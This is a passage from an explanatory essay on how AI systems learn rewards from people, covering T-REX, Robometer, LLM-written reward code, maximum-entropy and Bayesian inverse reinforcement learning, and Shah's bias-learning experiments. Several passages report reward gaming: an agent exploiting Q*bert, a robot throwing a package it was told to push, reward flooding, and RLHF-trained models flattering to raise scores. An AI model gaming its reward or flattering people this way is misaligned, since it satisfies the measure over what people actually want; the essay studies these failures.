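*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX to address a weakness of ordinary IRL. IRL normally looks for a reward under which the demonstrator did nearly as well as possible, so a system trained on that reward rarely does much better than the demonstrator. T-REX instead takes demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole attempts, scoring each by the total reward of the states along it. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere,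 which would give every attempt the same score.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 12 recordings of partly trained programs playing, with the on-screen score hidden. For most of the games, they took 6,000 pairs of short clips from the recordings and labelled which clip in each pair came from the higher-ranked recording. A neural network learned a reward function from these labels, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to play for that reward. This method, T-REX, beat the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, for example, T-REX scored 221 and the best recording scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best recording.

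These scores are the best of three training runs, and the rankings came from the games' real scores, which T-REX is meant to work without. The Q\*bert result is the most striking but the least convincing. T-REX scored 32,346 against 800, mostly by repeatedly getting an enemy to jump off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed. The learned reward tracked the real Q\*bert score poorly, so luck probably played a part.

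The results were weaker with human rankings, but still good. Paid online workers ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. Brown and colleagues also tried replacing the ranker with the assumption that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. This mostly worked about as well as the true ranking on simulated walking robots.

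The T-REX paper didn't compare its method with bias learning, and the comparison wouldn't have been fair, because T-REX gets rankings and Shah's algorithms don't. Still, T-REX learned from raw video the same year that Shah and his colleagues published results from small grid worlds. So a modest amount of extra information helped more than a more sophisticated model of the person, as Shah had guessed.

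*Robometer* applies the same idea to more than a million recordings, which cover 21 kinds of robot as well as human videos, and nobody ranks them by hand. Liang and colleagues generate the comparisons with simple rules:

- A successful attempt beats a failed one.
- A recording of the right task beats a recording of a different task.
- A recording that runs forwards beats one that partly runs backwards, which looks like a robot undoing its own work.

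The network also learns to estimate how much of a task is complete, on the assumption that experts make steady progress. A user can then type an instruction, and Robometer scores a video of the robot against it, with no new demonstrations. In its designers' tests, robots trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. But these comparisons are almost all about whether the robot did the job, and contain very little about how a particular person would like it done, which a demonstration can show.

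### Copying demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method and the first step of RLHF. In that step, the question is the state, the answer is the action, and the model learns to give the answer that a person wrote. Demonstrations usually take longer to produce than comparisons, because a person has to write an ideal answer rather than pick the better of two.

The standard objection is that small errors compound. Suppose a cloned driver takes a wrong turn at 1% of junctions and stays lost for the rest of the trip because it has never seen the roads beyond. On average, it will be lost for about 0.5 junctions on a 10-junction trip and about 37 on a 100-junction trip, so making the trip 10 times as long increases the damage about 70 times. A system with a reward function could plan a new route from wherever it ended up.

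How much this matters for language models is less clear. Zeng and colleagues cite recent work in which cloning does well on long tasks, at least in theory, when training finds the best possible fit. Language is also an easy environment in one respect, because the next state is always just the old text plus the word the model added. But models that stop after cloning generally do worse than models that go on to RLHF. One reason is that reinforcement learning lets a model find better answers than the ones people wrote for it.

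### Putting it in words

People usually tell one another what they want in words. Language models can turn an instruction into a reward function, either by writing the function as a program or by scoring the results directly.

*Eureka* (2023) introduced a widely used way to have a language model write the reward function. The model gets a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several candidate reward functions. A separate agent trains on each one, and a *fitness function* scores the trained agents. The language model then gets the best reward function, with statistics on its performance, and writes improved versions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods match or beat experts' reward functions on standard tasks for simulated robots.

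Eureka automates the hints, which designers are bad at writing, but it doesn't fully answer Shah's first claim because people still have to define success in the fitness function. If that definition is too crude, the search will find whatever satisfies it. Lee and colleagues told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka produced a reward that made the robot throw the package to the target. Its feedback consisted of numbers such as the success rate, and by that measure throwing was as good as pushing.

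The Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) to evaluate the trained robot. RDA splits the instruction into steps, films the robot, and has the model score each step from 0 to 1 and explain the score. This list of steps works as a *rubric*, a written set of requirements that a model scores one by one. Developers can also use rubrics for essays or medical advice, or replace them with general principles that a model applies to every answer.

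In one round, the robot leaned on the box with its chest. The vision-language model scored the step "place both hands on the box" 0.5, and its output mentioned the weak contact. RDA then rewrote the reward so that the robot got no reward for pushing the box forward unless both hands were touching it. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's robots scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's and 0.25 for robots trained on the hand-written rewards.

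But another model, GPT-4.1, gave those scores, so they show that RDA satisfies a model's reading of the instruction, which isn't quite the same as satisfying a person. The scores can also be unreliable. Liang and colleagues note that vision-language models used without further training often give noisy or inconsistent rewards for video. RDA also needs a lot of training, since five rounds of eight candidates means 40 training runs for each humanoid task.

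*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why rewards written by language models go wrong in small grid worlds. Two faults were common. One was *reward flooding*, where the agent collects so many points for hints that it has little reason to finish the task. The other was misunderstanding the simulator, such as what a variable means. On one task with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with no hints, and 97.6% of the time when the language model could revise its reward after seeing diagnostics from short training runs.

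Much of the gain came from telling the language model about the common faults, rather than from the diagnostics. When Wang and colleagues gave that advice both with and without revision, none of six comparisons across three models and two tasks showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising. A language model's first attempt can also do harm. In a small maze with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no hints and 38% with hints that a language model wrote in a single attempt, though results varied a lot between runs.

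### What developers use

Developers of language models combine several of these methods. Zeng and colleagues describe imitation followed by RLHF as the standard process, and automatic checkers (the verifiable rewards of the previous section) as a newer addition for mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why checkers don't replace the other methods. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, only on rules that a program could check, and the model mixed languages within its answers. For R1, DeepSeek used checkers first and then added demonstrations and preferences to improve the writing.

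Robotics is less settled. Lee and colleagues credit hand-written rewards for many successes in simulation, such as four-legged robots that cross rough ground. For real robots, developers increasingly train models to estimate progress from video. For example, π\*0.6 learns to estimate how far it is from finishing a task, according to Liang and colleagues.

The methods in wide use need a person to judge, demonstrate or describe the task, or a program to check the result. They mostly do not infer a goal from people's everyday behavior, and none of them is IRL in the narrow sense.

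| Method | What people supply | What the system learns | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (RLHF) | Choices between two results | A reward, then a policy | People's time, then reinforcement learning | Flattery and other tricks that raise the score |
| Ranked attempts (T-REX) | Demonstrations and their order | A reward, then a policy | Ranking, then reinforcement learning | A reward that stops making sense beyond the examples |
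| Copying | Good demonstrations | A policy | Expert demonstrations | Errors that compound in unfamiliar states |
| Rubrics and principles | Written requirements | A policy that earns good marks | Running the marking model | Mistakes by the marking model |
| Reward code from a language model | A description and a test of success | A reward program, then a policy | A training run for every candidate | Success by the wrong means |
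| IRL | A record of behaviour | A reward, then a policy | A planner, often run many times | Mistakes that pass for preferences |

### When IRL is still the better choice

IRL makes most sense when people already produce many examples of the behaviour. A navigation company has records of millions of trips, so it doesn't need to pay people to demonstrate driving to work.

Learning from behaviour also helps when nobody qualified to judge is available. The drivers who made last year's trips aren't around to compare routes, and a stranger looking at two lines on a map wouldn't know which one a local would take. In those cases the behaviour may be the only good evidence of what people want.

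The last reason to use IRL is that the goal must carry over to new settings, such as a destination that no recorded driver visited. Rewards learned from comparisons can carry over too, but someone has to make the comparisons first.

Route planning meets all three conditions. A household robot usually meets only the last, because it has just a handful of demonstrations to learn from and its owner can answer questions.

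## How does inverse reinforcement learning get a reward from behaviour?

An IRL algorithm needs a Markov decision process without a reward, a record of what a demonstrator did in it, and an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this assumption the *model of behaviour*. They call the rewards that fit the demonstrations under it the *feasible set*.

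In the simplest model, the demonstrator always acts optimally. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing perfectly from then on. A reward belongs to the feasible set if, in every state the demonstrator reaches, the action they took has the highest *Q* or ties for it. That lets in a lot of rewards:

- *Zero everywhere.* All actions tie.
- *Rescaled rewards.* Doubling every reward doubles every *Q*, and the best action stays the best.
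- *Shaped rewards.* These add the potential-based hint γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), for any potential Φ.
- *Rewards that differ where nobody went.* A driver who never goes near the docks reveals very little about how he would choose between the roads there.

Rescaling and shaping are mostly harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that neither changes the optimal policy, whatever the transitions are. The other two cause problems. A planner that maximises a reward of zero can do anything, and a planner that has to cross the docks may be using reward values that the observed behaviour did not constrain.

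### Margins and feature counts

In 2000 Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest *margin*. This excludes a reward of zero, which gives no margin. In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea by requiring a larger margin over behaviour that differed more from the demonstrator's. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues later objected that margin methods assume the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. Real demonstrations are noisy, and people care about things that the researchers' list of features leaves out.

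Suppose three roads lead to the office. Road A takes 10 minutes and has a toll, while roads B and C are free and take 15 and 20 minutes. Of 100 drivers, 30 take A, 60 take B and 10 take C. Suppose also that each minute lowers a driver's reward by *a* and the toll lowers it by *b*, with the same values for everyone. The rewards for the three roads are then −(10*a* + *b*), −15*a* and −20*a*. If every driver chose optimally, all three would have to be equal, which is possible only if *a* and *b* are both zero. That reward is useless because it is the same for every road, whatever its travel time or toll.

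Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a system can imitate the drivers without finding their reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as minutes and tolls. A policy's *feature counts* are its average total of each feature per trip. For the 100 drivers, these are 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 14 minutes and 0.3 tolls. Any policy with the same counts has the same average cost, 14*a* + 0.3*b*, so it does as well as the drivers whatever *a* and *b* are.

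More than one mix of routes can match the counts. Suppose there is also a free road D that takes 25 minutes. If 30% of drivers took A, 65% took B and 5% took D, they would also average 14 minutes and 0.3 tolls. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer the real mix to this one.

### Maximum entropy, step by step

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed breaking the tie by choosing the most random mix that has the right feature counts. They measured randomness by *entropy*, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is highest when all routes are equally likely. They reasoned that a less random mix would contain a pattern for which the data provide no evidence.

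The derivation is short if the routes can be listed. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of route *i*, *f*ᵢ its features, and *f̄* the drivers' average feature counts.

1. *Set up the problem.* Maximise −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, subject to Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ = *f̄* and Σ *p*ᵢ = 1.
2. *Turn the conditions into penalties.* Give each feature a multiplier, collected in a list θ, and give the condition that probabilities add up to 1 a multiplier μ. The quantity to maximise becomes −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + θ·(Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + μ(Σ *p*ᵢ − 1).
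3. *Set the derivative to zero.* For each route, −ln *p*ᵢ − 1 + θ·*f*ᵢ + μ = 0. So *p*ᵢ = exp(θ·*f*ᵢ) / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of exp(θ·*f*) over all the routes.
4. *Fit the multipliers to the data.* The average log-probability of a recorded trip is *L*(θ) = θ·*f̄* − ln *Z*. The best θ makes this as large as possible.
5. *Find the gradient.* The derivative of ln *Z* is Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, so the gradient of *L* is *f̄* − Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ.

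The multipliers were introduced to enforce the feature counts, but in the step 3 formula they act as reward weights. That formula is also Boltzmann rationality, which here follows from maximising entropy. The gradient in step 5 is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's. If the drivers pay fewer tolls than the model predicts, the next update lowers the reward weight on tolls.

For the three roads, the probability of each is proportional to exp(−*a* × minutes − *b* × toll), and the shares give the weights directly:

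- Six times as many drivers take B as take C, which is 5 minutes slower. So exp(5*a*) = 6, and *a* = ln(6)/5 = 0.358.
- Twice as many take B as take A, which is 5 minutes faster but has the toll. So exp(*b* − 5*a*) = 2, and *b* = 5*a* + ln(2) = 2.485.

Dividing *b* by *a* shows that the drivers treat the toll like 6.9 extra minutes.

With many routes and features there is no such shortcut, and the algorithm has to follow the gradient. If both weights start at zero, the model sends a third of drivers down each road. They average 15 minutes and 0.33 tolls, so the gradient is 14 − 15 = −1 for minutes and 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03 for tolls. Moving a tenth of that distance gives *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.003. The model now sends 51% of drivers down the fast toll road, and drivers average 13.4 minutes and 0.51 tolls. They are now too quick and pay too many tolls, so the next update lowers *a* and raises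 *b*. With small enough steps, the weights settle at *a* = 0.358 and *b* = 2.485.

This model rules out the zero reward, which predicts equal shares. It also fixes the reward's scale, since doubling both weights leaves B as the best road but changes the predicted shares to about 20%, 78% and 2%. Shaping remains undetectable because it leaves this kind of policy unchanged too, as Gleave and Toyer prove.

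The weights also apply to new destinations, unlike a copy of the drivers' behaviour. Suppose drivers can reach a new destination through a toll tunnel in 16 minutes or by a free road in 20. The model predicts that 26% of them will take the tunnel.

### Where the planner comes in

On a real map there are far too many routes to list, so the algorithm works out the probabilities one junction at a time, starting from the destination. Gleave and Toyer give the equations, known as *soft value iteration*:

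*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the expected value of *V*(*s*′)

*V*(*s*) = ln Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), summed over the actions

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))

An ordinary planner would set *V*(*s*) to the largest *Q*. The logarithm of the sum is a softer maximum, which allows for drivers who don't always choose the best road. One round of learning then goes as follows:

1. Run this planner with the current reward weights to get a policy.
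2. Follow the policy forwards from the start to get the model's feature counts.
3. Subtract them from the demonstrator's counts and adjust the weights.

The planner therefore runs again after every adjustment. The same procedure can be used with a neural network instead of the weighted sum of features, although the entropy argument in steps 1 to 3 of the derivation no longer applies. Gleave and Toyer report that the procedure still seems to work well in practice.

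The 2008 version is flawed when outcomes are partly random, because it measures the entropy of whole trips, including chance events that the driver doesn't control. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a safe path always reaches a state worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it only half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Extending the 2008 formula to this case treats the agent as if it could choose the shortcut's good outcome for a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69 points. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the formula predicts that it would take the shortcut. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced this measure with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

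Economists had reached almost the same formula in the 1980s from a different assumption. In their models, every driver takes the road that is best for him, but the researcher can't see all his reasons. For example, one driver takes road C to drop off a parcel. If these hidden reasons follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the shares come out exactly as in step 3. So the 10% who took road C may have made a mistake or had a good reason, and we can't tell which from the shares alone.

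### Keeping several rewards in play

Maximum entropy gives one set of weights for a chosen list of features. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives every candidate reward a probability. It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

*P*(reward | behaviour) ∝ *P*(reward) × *P*(behaviour | reward).

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use the standard version, in which the demonstrator is Boltzmann rational and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)). They assume that β is known. It measures how reliable the demonstrator is, from 0 for completely random to infinity for perfect. *Q* is the ordinary value, calculated with perfect choices from the next step onwards, so a driver in this model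 may choose badly at this junction but values each road as if he will choose perfectly at all the later ones. The soft values in maximum-entropy IRL also allow for later mistakes. The two models agree for a single choice between three roads, with no later junctions.

Suppose road B also has a view of the river. The drivers might not mind the toll. If each minute of travel lowers the reward by 0.11 and the view raises it by 1.24, as much as saving about 11 minutes, the model again predicts shares of exactly 30%, 60% and 10%. If the prior gives the toll explanation and the view explanation a 50% chance each, observing a million more trips to the office will leave them at 50% each.

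The difference matters at the tunnel, where neither road has a view. The toll explanation predicts that 26% of drivers will take the tunnel, and the view explanation predicts 61%. An app that must recommend one road can average the two rewards. The free road is ahead by 1.05 points if the toll explanation is right, and the tunnel is ahead by 0.44 if the view explanation is right. The free road's average lead is therefore about 0.31. Averaging needs only one run of the planner, because a policy's total under the average reward equals the average of its totals under the separate rewards.

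A good average isn't always enough, so Bajgar and colleagues want a policy that is *probably approximately correct*, one that comes within a small distance ε of the best possible total with probability at least 1 − δ. If two equally likely explanations imply different best roads, neither road could meet a 90% standard when ε is small. To meet the standard, they ask the demonstrator to start from whichever state would reveal most about where the learned policy might be wrong.

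An earlier rule from Kweon and colleagues favoured starting points where the demonstrator's actions were hard to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a small grid with a "jail" square that has no exit. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the demonstrator's choices there stay unpredictable however many demonstrations the algorithm receives, and the rule can keep selecting that useless starting point forever.

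Bayesian IRL represents the ambiguity much more faithfully than a single answer does, but it takes a lot of computation. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had shown it working only in relatively simple settings, such as MDPs with few states and actions. It also usually assumes that there is one fixed, unknown reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu drop that assumption in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and let the reward for the same action vary between occasions. Methods that match only averages can't distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same mean.

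### Adversarial methods

A walking robot's joints can take any angle, so a table cannot have an entry for every state. Guided Cost Learning (2016) keeps the maximum-entropy gradient but estimates the model's half of it from samples. It replaces the exact planner with reinforcement learning, runs it for only a few steps after each change to the reward, and reweights the resulting attempts to correct for the out-of-date policy.

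*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published the same year, trains two neural networks with opposing objectives. The *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given pair of state and action came from the demonstrator. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator rates as likely to be the demonstrator's. No one has to specify how actions change the state, because the system only needs to try actions and observe the results.

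GAIL copies behaviour but doesn't produce a usable reward. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, an optimal discriminator always outputs 50%, which is as uninformative as a reward of zero. Before that point, the discriminator's scores reflect how often the demonstrator and the policy visit each state, which depends on the training environment as well as the goal.

*Adversarial IRL* (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to recover a reward by giving the discriminator a particular form:

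*D* = exp *f* / (exp *f* + π(*a* | *s*)).

When the policy π matches the demonstrator, *D* is one half, so exp *f* must equal π and *f* must equal ln π. For the three roads that means −1.20, −0.51 and −2.30, which are just the logarithms of the drivers' shares. To get something more useful, AIRL splits *f* into two learned parts:

*f* = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*).

The terms with *h* have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb whatever depends on the route ahead, which should leave only the reward in *g*. Fu and colleagues proved that *g* equals the true reward plus a constant, but only if the environment is deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone. Driving partly fits these conditions, since minutes and tolls belong to a stretch of road, which is the state, but the penalty for an awkward right turn depends on the action.

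In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. According to Rawat and Rust, the GAIL policy failed completely, while an ant trained from scratch on the AIRL reward learned a new crawling gait.

Good behaviour in the original environment is weaker evidence that an algorithm has found the right reward. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over. In one of them, Hopper, a robot can learn to move seemingly competently from a constant positive reward at every step until it falls. An algorithm whose rewards are always positive can therefore appear to succeed at such a task whatever it has learned. Gleave and Toyer recommend using tasks of fixed length to compare methods.

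### When a learned reward carries over

The toll and view explanations both fit the three roads perfectly, but that is not evidence for either, because each has two adjustable weights and three shares that add up to 100% contain only two independent numbers. Watching the same drivers at the tunnel would distinguish between the explanations, because they predict very different shares there.

The same count works for a whole map. The small town with 1,000 stretches of road and three turns from each needed 3,000 rewards, but a complete description of how drivers behave on the way to one destination has only 2,000 free numbers, because the three turn probabilities for each stretch add up to 1. The difference is 1,000, one for each stretch, which is also how many numbers define a potential Φ. Rawat and Rust show that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity if the transitions, the discount factor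 and the maximum-entropy policy are known exactly. One reward that always fits is ln π, the logarithm of each turn's probability, which contains no more information than a copy of the behaviour.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what changes. Suppose the learned table contains a potential of 5 on one slip road, so every turn onto it earns 5 extra points and every turn off it loses 5. A trip that uses the slip road gains nothing overall. If drivers want to go somewhere new on the same map, the potentials still cancel, ignoring discounting, because all routes between two points share the same start and finish. IRL is therefore fairly safe to use for new destinations, provided the recorded trips cover the roads involved.

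Suppose roadworks divert one of those turns to a different street. The table still gives 5 points for making the turn, but the car never reaches the slip road, where it would lose them again, so the planner will favour the diversion for no good reason. A reward that also depended on where the car ended up would avoid this particular error. But Rawat and Rust explain that different rewards of the usual kind, with one number for each state and action, can fit the old behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour from one another once the transitions change.

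One solution is to fix part of the reward by assumption. Economists often choose an *anchor action* in each state and treat its reward as known. Rawat and Rust describe work in which Lee and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Reward Design Agent) applied AIRL to readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They assumed that giving up has a reward of zero, then used the learned reward to predict the effect of moving the paywall. If the anchor is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong prediction. Some predictions are safer because they are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour.

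The alternative is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. In 2021 Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different transitions can identify the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when data are limited, the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so more data from those environments cannot remove it.

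They tested this on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method was given 100 demonstrations, either all from one environment or from a set of ten, and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. In some sets the ten environments differed from one another by about the same amount, and in others the differences were uneven. The table gives the loss compared with the best possible policy in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100.

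| Method | Training environments | Loss, even differences | Loss, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | Chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copying (behavioural cloning) | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copying designed for varied environments (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With one training environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a policy that simply copied the demonstrator, contrary to the usual argument for IRL. With several environments that differed evenly, IRL did much better, but so did copying, so most of that improvement came from the variety of the data. IRL had its clearest advantage when the environments differed unevenly, and only when the algorithm could choose where to watch the demonstrator.

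These are tiny simulations, and the demonstrator behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed. The rewards also had no features shared across states, such as minutes and tolls. A real navigation system has these, so it can apply what it learns in one state to another. But somebody has to choose the features, and the example with the view shows what can happen if they leave one out.

In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the algorithm learned about as much from 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose as from 100 in mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that he has no preference among the other squares.

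Sometimes no second environment is available and nobody can justify an anchor. Lazzati and Metelli sort the methods for this situation into three groups. Most plan with whichever reward the algorithm found, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Cautious methods choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the feasible set, which can be far too conservative and hard to compute. The rest average over the rewards in the set, as in the tunnel example.

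Averaging requires a decision about how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some behaviours more likely than others before any data arrive. They construct sets of rewards that avoid this bias and derive a formula for the average, so a planner needs to run only once. Averaging is a sensible choice under uncertainty, but it adds no information about the demonstrator. If the drivers took road B for the view, an app that averages the two explanations will still send them down the free road when they would have been better off in the tunnel.

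## What happened when a system had to learn people's biases from data?

A driver who sits in the same jam every Friday either misjudges the traffic or likes something about the motorway. Shah and his co-authors hoped a system could tell which from data by learning how the driver plans as well as what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had already proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of behavioural data is enough on its own to tell the two apart.

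### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R*. To keep the problem simple, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. A driver who takes the old bridge may therefore love tolls, hate tolls or care only about something unrelated to the trip, if his planner is a fixed habit of taking the old bridge.

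That explanation is hard to believe, but another is more troublesome. Let −*p* be the planner that responds to any reward as *p* would respond to its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*. In the example of the two bridges, if a pound of toll counts as three minutes, the motorway scores −29 and the old bridge −26, so a competent driver takes the old bridge. A driver who wanted to waste time and money would score them 29 and 26, but if he always chose the worst route by his own scores, he would take the old bridge too. An app that inferred this reversed reward and then planned well would send the driver over the motorway.

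A second environment can resolve some of the ambiguity in ordinary IRL, but it doesn't help here because the perverse driver and the competent one behave identically on every map.

A rule that prefers the simplest explanation would pass over the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward. Every pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, since running the planner on the reward does so. The fixed-habit explanation adds almost nothing to the policy, so its program is close to the shortest possible. The perverse explanation needs only two extra minus signs. The true explanation is longer because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much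 they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that meet the paper's definition of "reasonable", and the claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture. But the reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture, because it is about as simple as the true pair and leads to the opposite recommendations.

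People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they plan, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. A learning system needs some such assumptions too, and the practical question is how strong they have to be.

### What Shah and his co-authors assumed

Machine learning has several "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no algorithm can learn without assumptions. They rarely cause problems in practice, and Shah suspected that this one wouldn't either. Shah and colleagues added two assumptions and tested whether they were enough.

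The first assumption is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In the code, a single neural network served as the planner for every task, with a small penalty on large weights to keep it simple. This is already a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Yet it doesn't rule out the perverse driver, because he plans consistently too.

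The second assumption has to exclude this driver, and it comes in two versions. In one, the observer knows the person's reward for some tasks. For example, if the observer knows that the driver wants a short trip on Mondays, and he takes a fairly short one, he isn't trying to waste time. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the person plans nearly optimally.

Knowing a reward means knowing the exact numbers, which is a lot to ask. In his interview with Shah, Filan suggested borrowing a trick from economics experiments and paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so by the standard theory of expected utility they are worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas £200 may not be worth twice £100. (The trick stops working when someone holds all the tickets.)

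### A planner that can run backwards

The planner was a *value iteration network*, a design from *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state, then repeatedly sets each state's value to its largest *Q*.

Suppose a grid contains a single reward of 10, which the agent can collect once, and γ is 0.9. The first update gives the reward's square a value of 10. The second gives the squares next to it a value of 9, the third gives the next squares out 8.1, and so on until every square has a value. The best move is then always towards the neighbour with the highest value.

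Tamar and colleagues noticed that image-recognition networks contain the operations needed for value iteration. A convolution computes a weighted sum of each square's neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. If the weights are the discounted probabilities of moving to each neighbour, the convolution calculates the expected value of an action. One round of value iteration consists of one convolution per action, followed by a step that keeps the largest result. Their network repeats this round a fixed number of times.

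Training can set the network's weights so that it plans as a biased person would. Overconfidence, for example, corresponds roughly to weights that make slips too unlikely. The network is also differentiable, so the algorithm can use it to infer rewards from actions. It starts with a guessed reward for every square, compares the predicted actions with the real ones, and keeps adjusting the guesses to make the real actions more probable.

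The number of repetitions matters because each one carries value only about one square further. Tamar and colleagues used more repetitions for larger grids, and in one experiment they used 10 for 8×8 grids and 20 for 16×16. Shah and his co-authors used 10 for 14×14 grids, which Shah told Filan was probably too few for the network to represent exact value iteration. By working out the right weights by hand, he had also found that the original design couldn't express the optimal planner for his grids. He added one more layer, and the trained network worked much better.

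### Two algorithms

*Algorithm 1* uses the known rewards:

1. Train the network on tasks where both the reward and the behaviour are known, until it predicts the behaviour from the reward.
2. Freeze the network, which should now contain the person's biases, and infer the rewards for the remaining tasks.

*Algorithm 2* has no known rewards and relies on near-optimality:

1. Generate random tasks and compute the optimal policy for each one.
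2. Train the network to imitate those policies.
3. Use this network to infer a first guess at the person's rewards.
4. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

In step 4, the network's starting point is the only thing that keeps it near optimal planning. Filan pointed out that this makes the strength of the assumption depend on incidental settings, such as how long training lasts, and that a penalty for moving away from the optimal network would be easier to control. Shah agreed that a penalty sounded better. He said that starting from the optimum was the first approach he thought of, and it seemed to work.

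### Twelve simulated people

The demonstrators were programs that moved around randomly generated grids. Each 14×14 grid had walls and seven squares with non-zero rewards, some of them negative. A demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, and the other five basic types each had a bias:

- The *naive* type overvalues immediate rewards. It sets off for a large reward and stops at a small one on the way.
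- The *sophisticated* type has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer and riskier path to avoid the temptation.
- The *myopic* type plans only a few steps ahead and never considers distant rewards.
- The *overconfident* type underestimates the chance of slipping, so it walks close to penalties.
- The *underconfident* type overestimates that chance and makes needless detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, making twelve in all.

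Shah and colleagues gave each algorithm 8,000 demonstrations, each from a different grid, and averaged the results over ten runs. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of the demonstrations came with their rewards. Algorithm 2 got no rewards, but it also generated 7,000 optimal policies for its starting point. Each demonstration was a complete policy, with the demonstrator's choice in every square of the grid, so it contained far more information than a recorded trip would.

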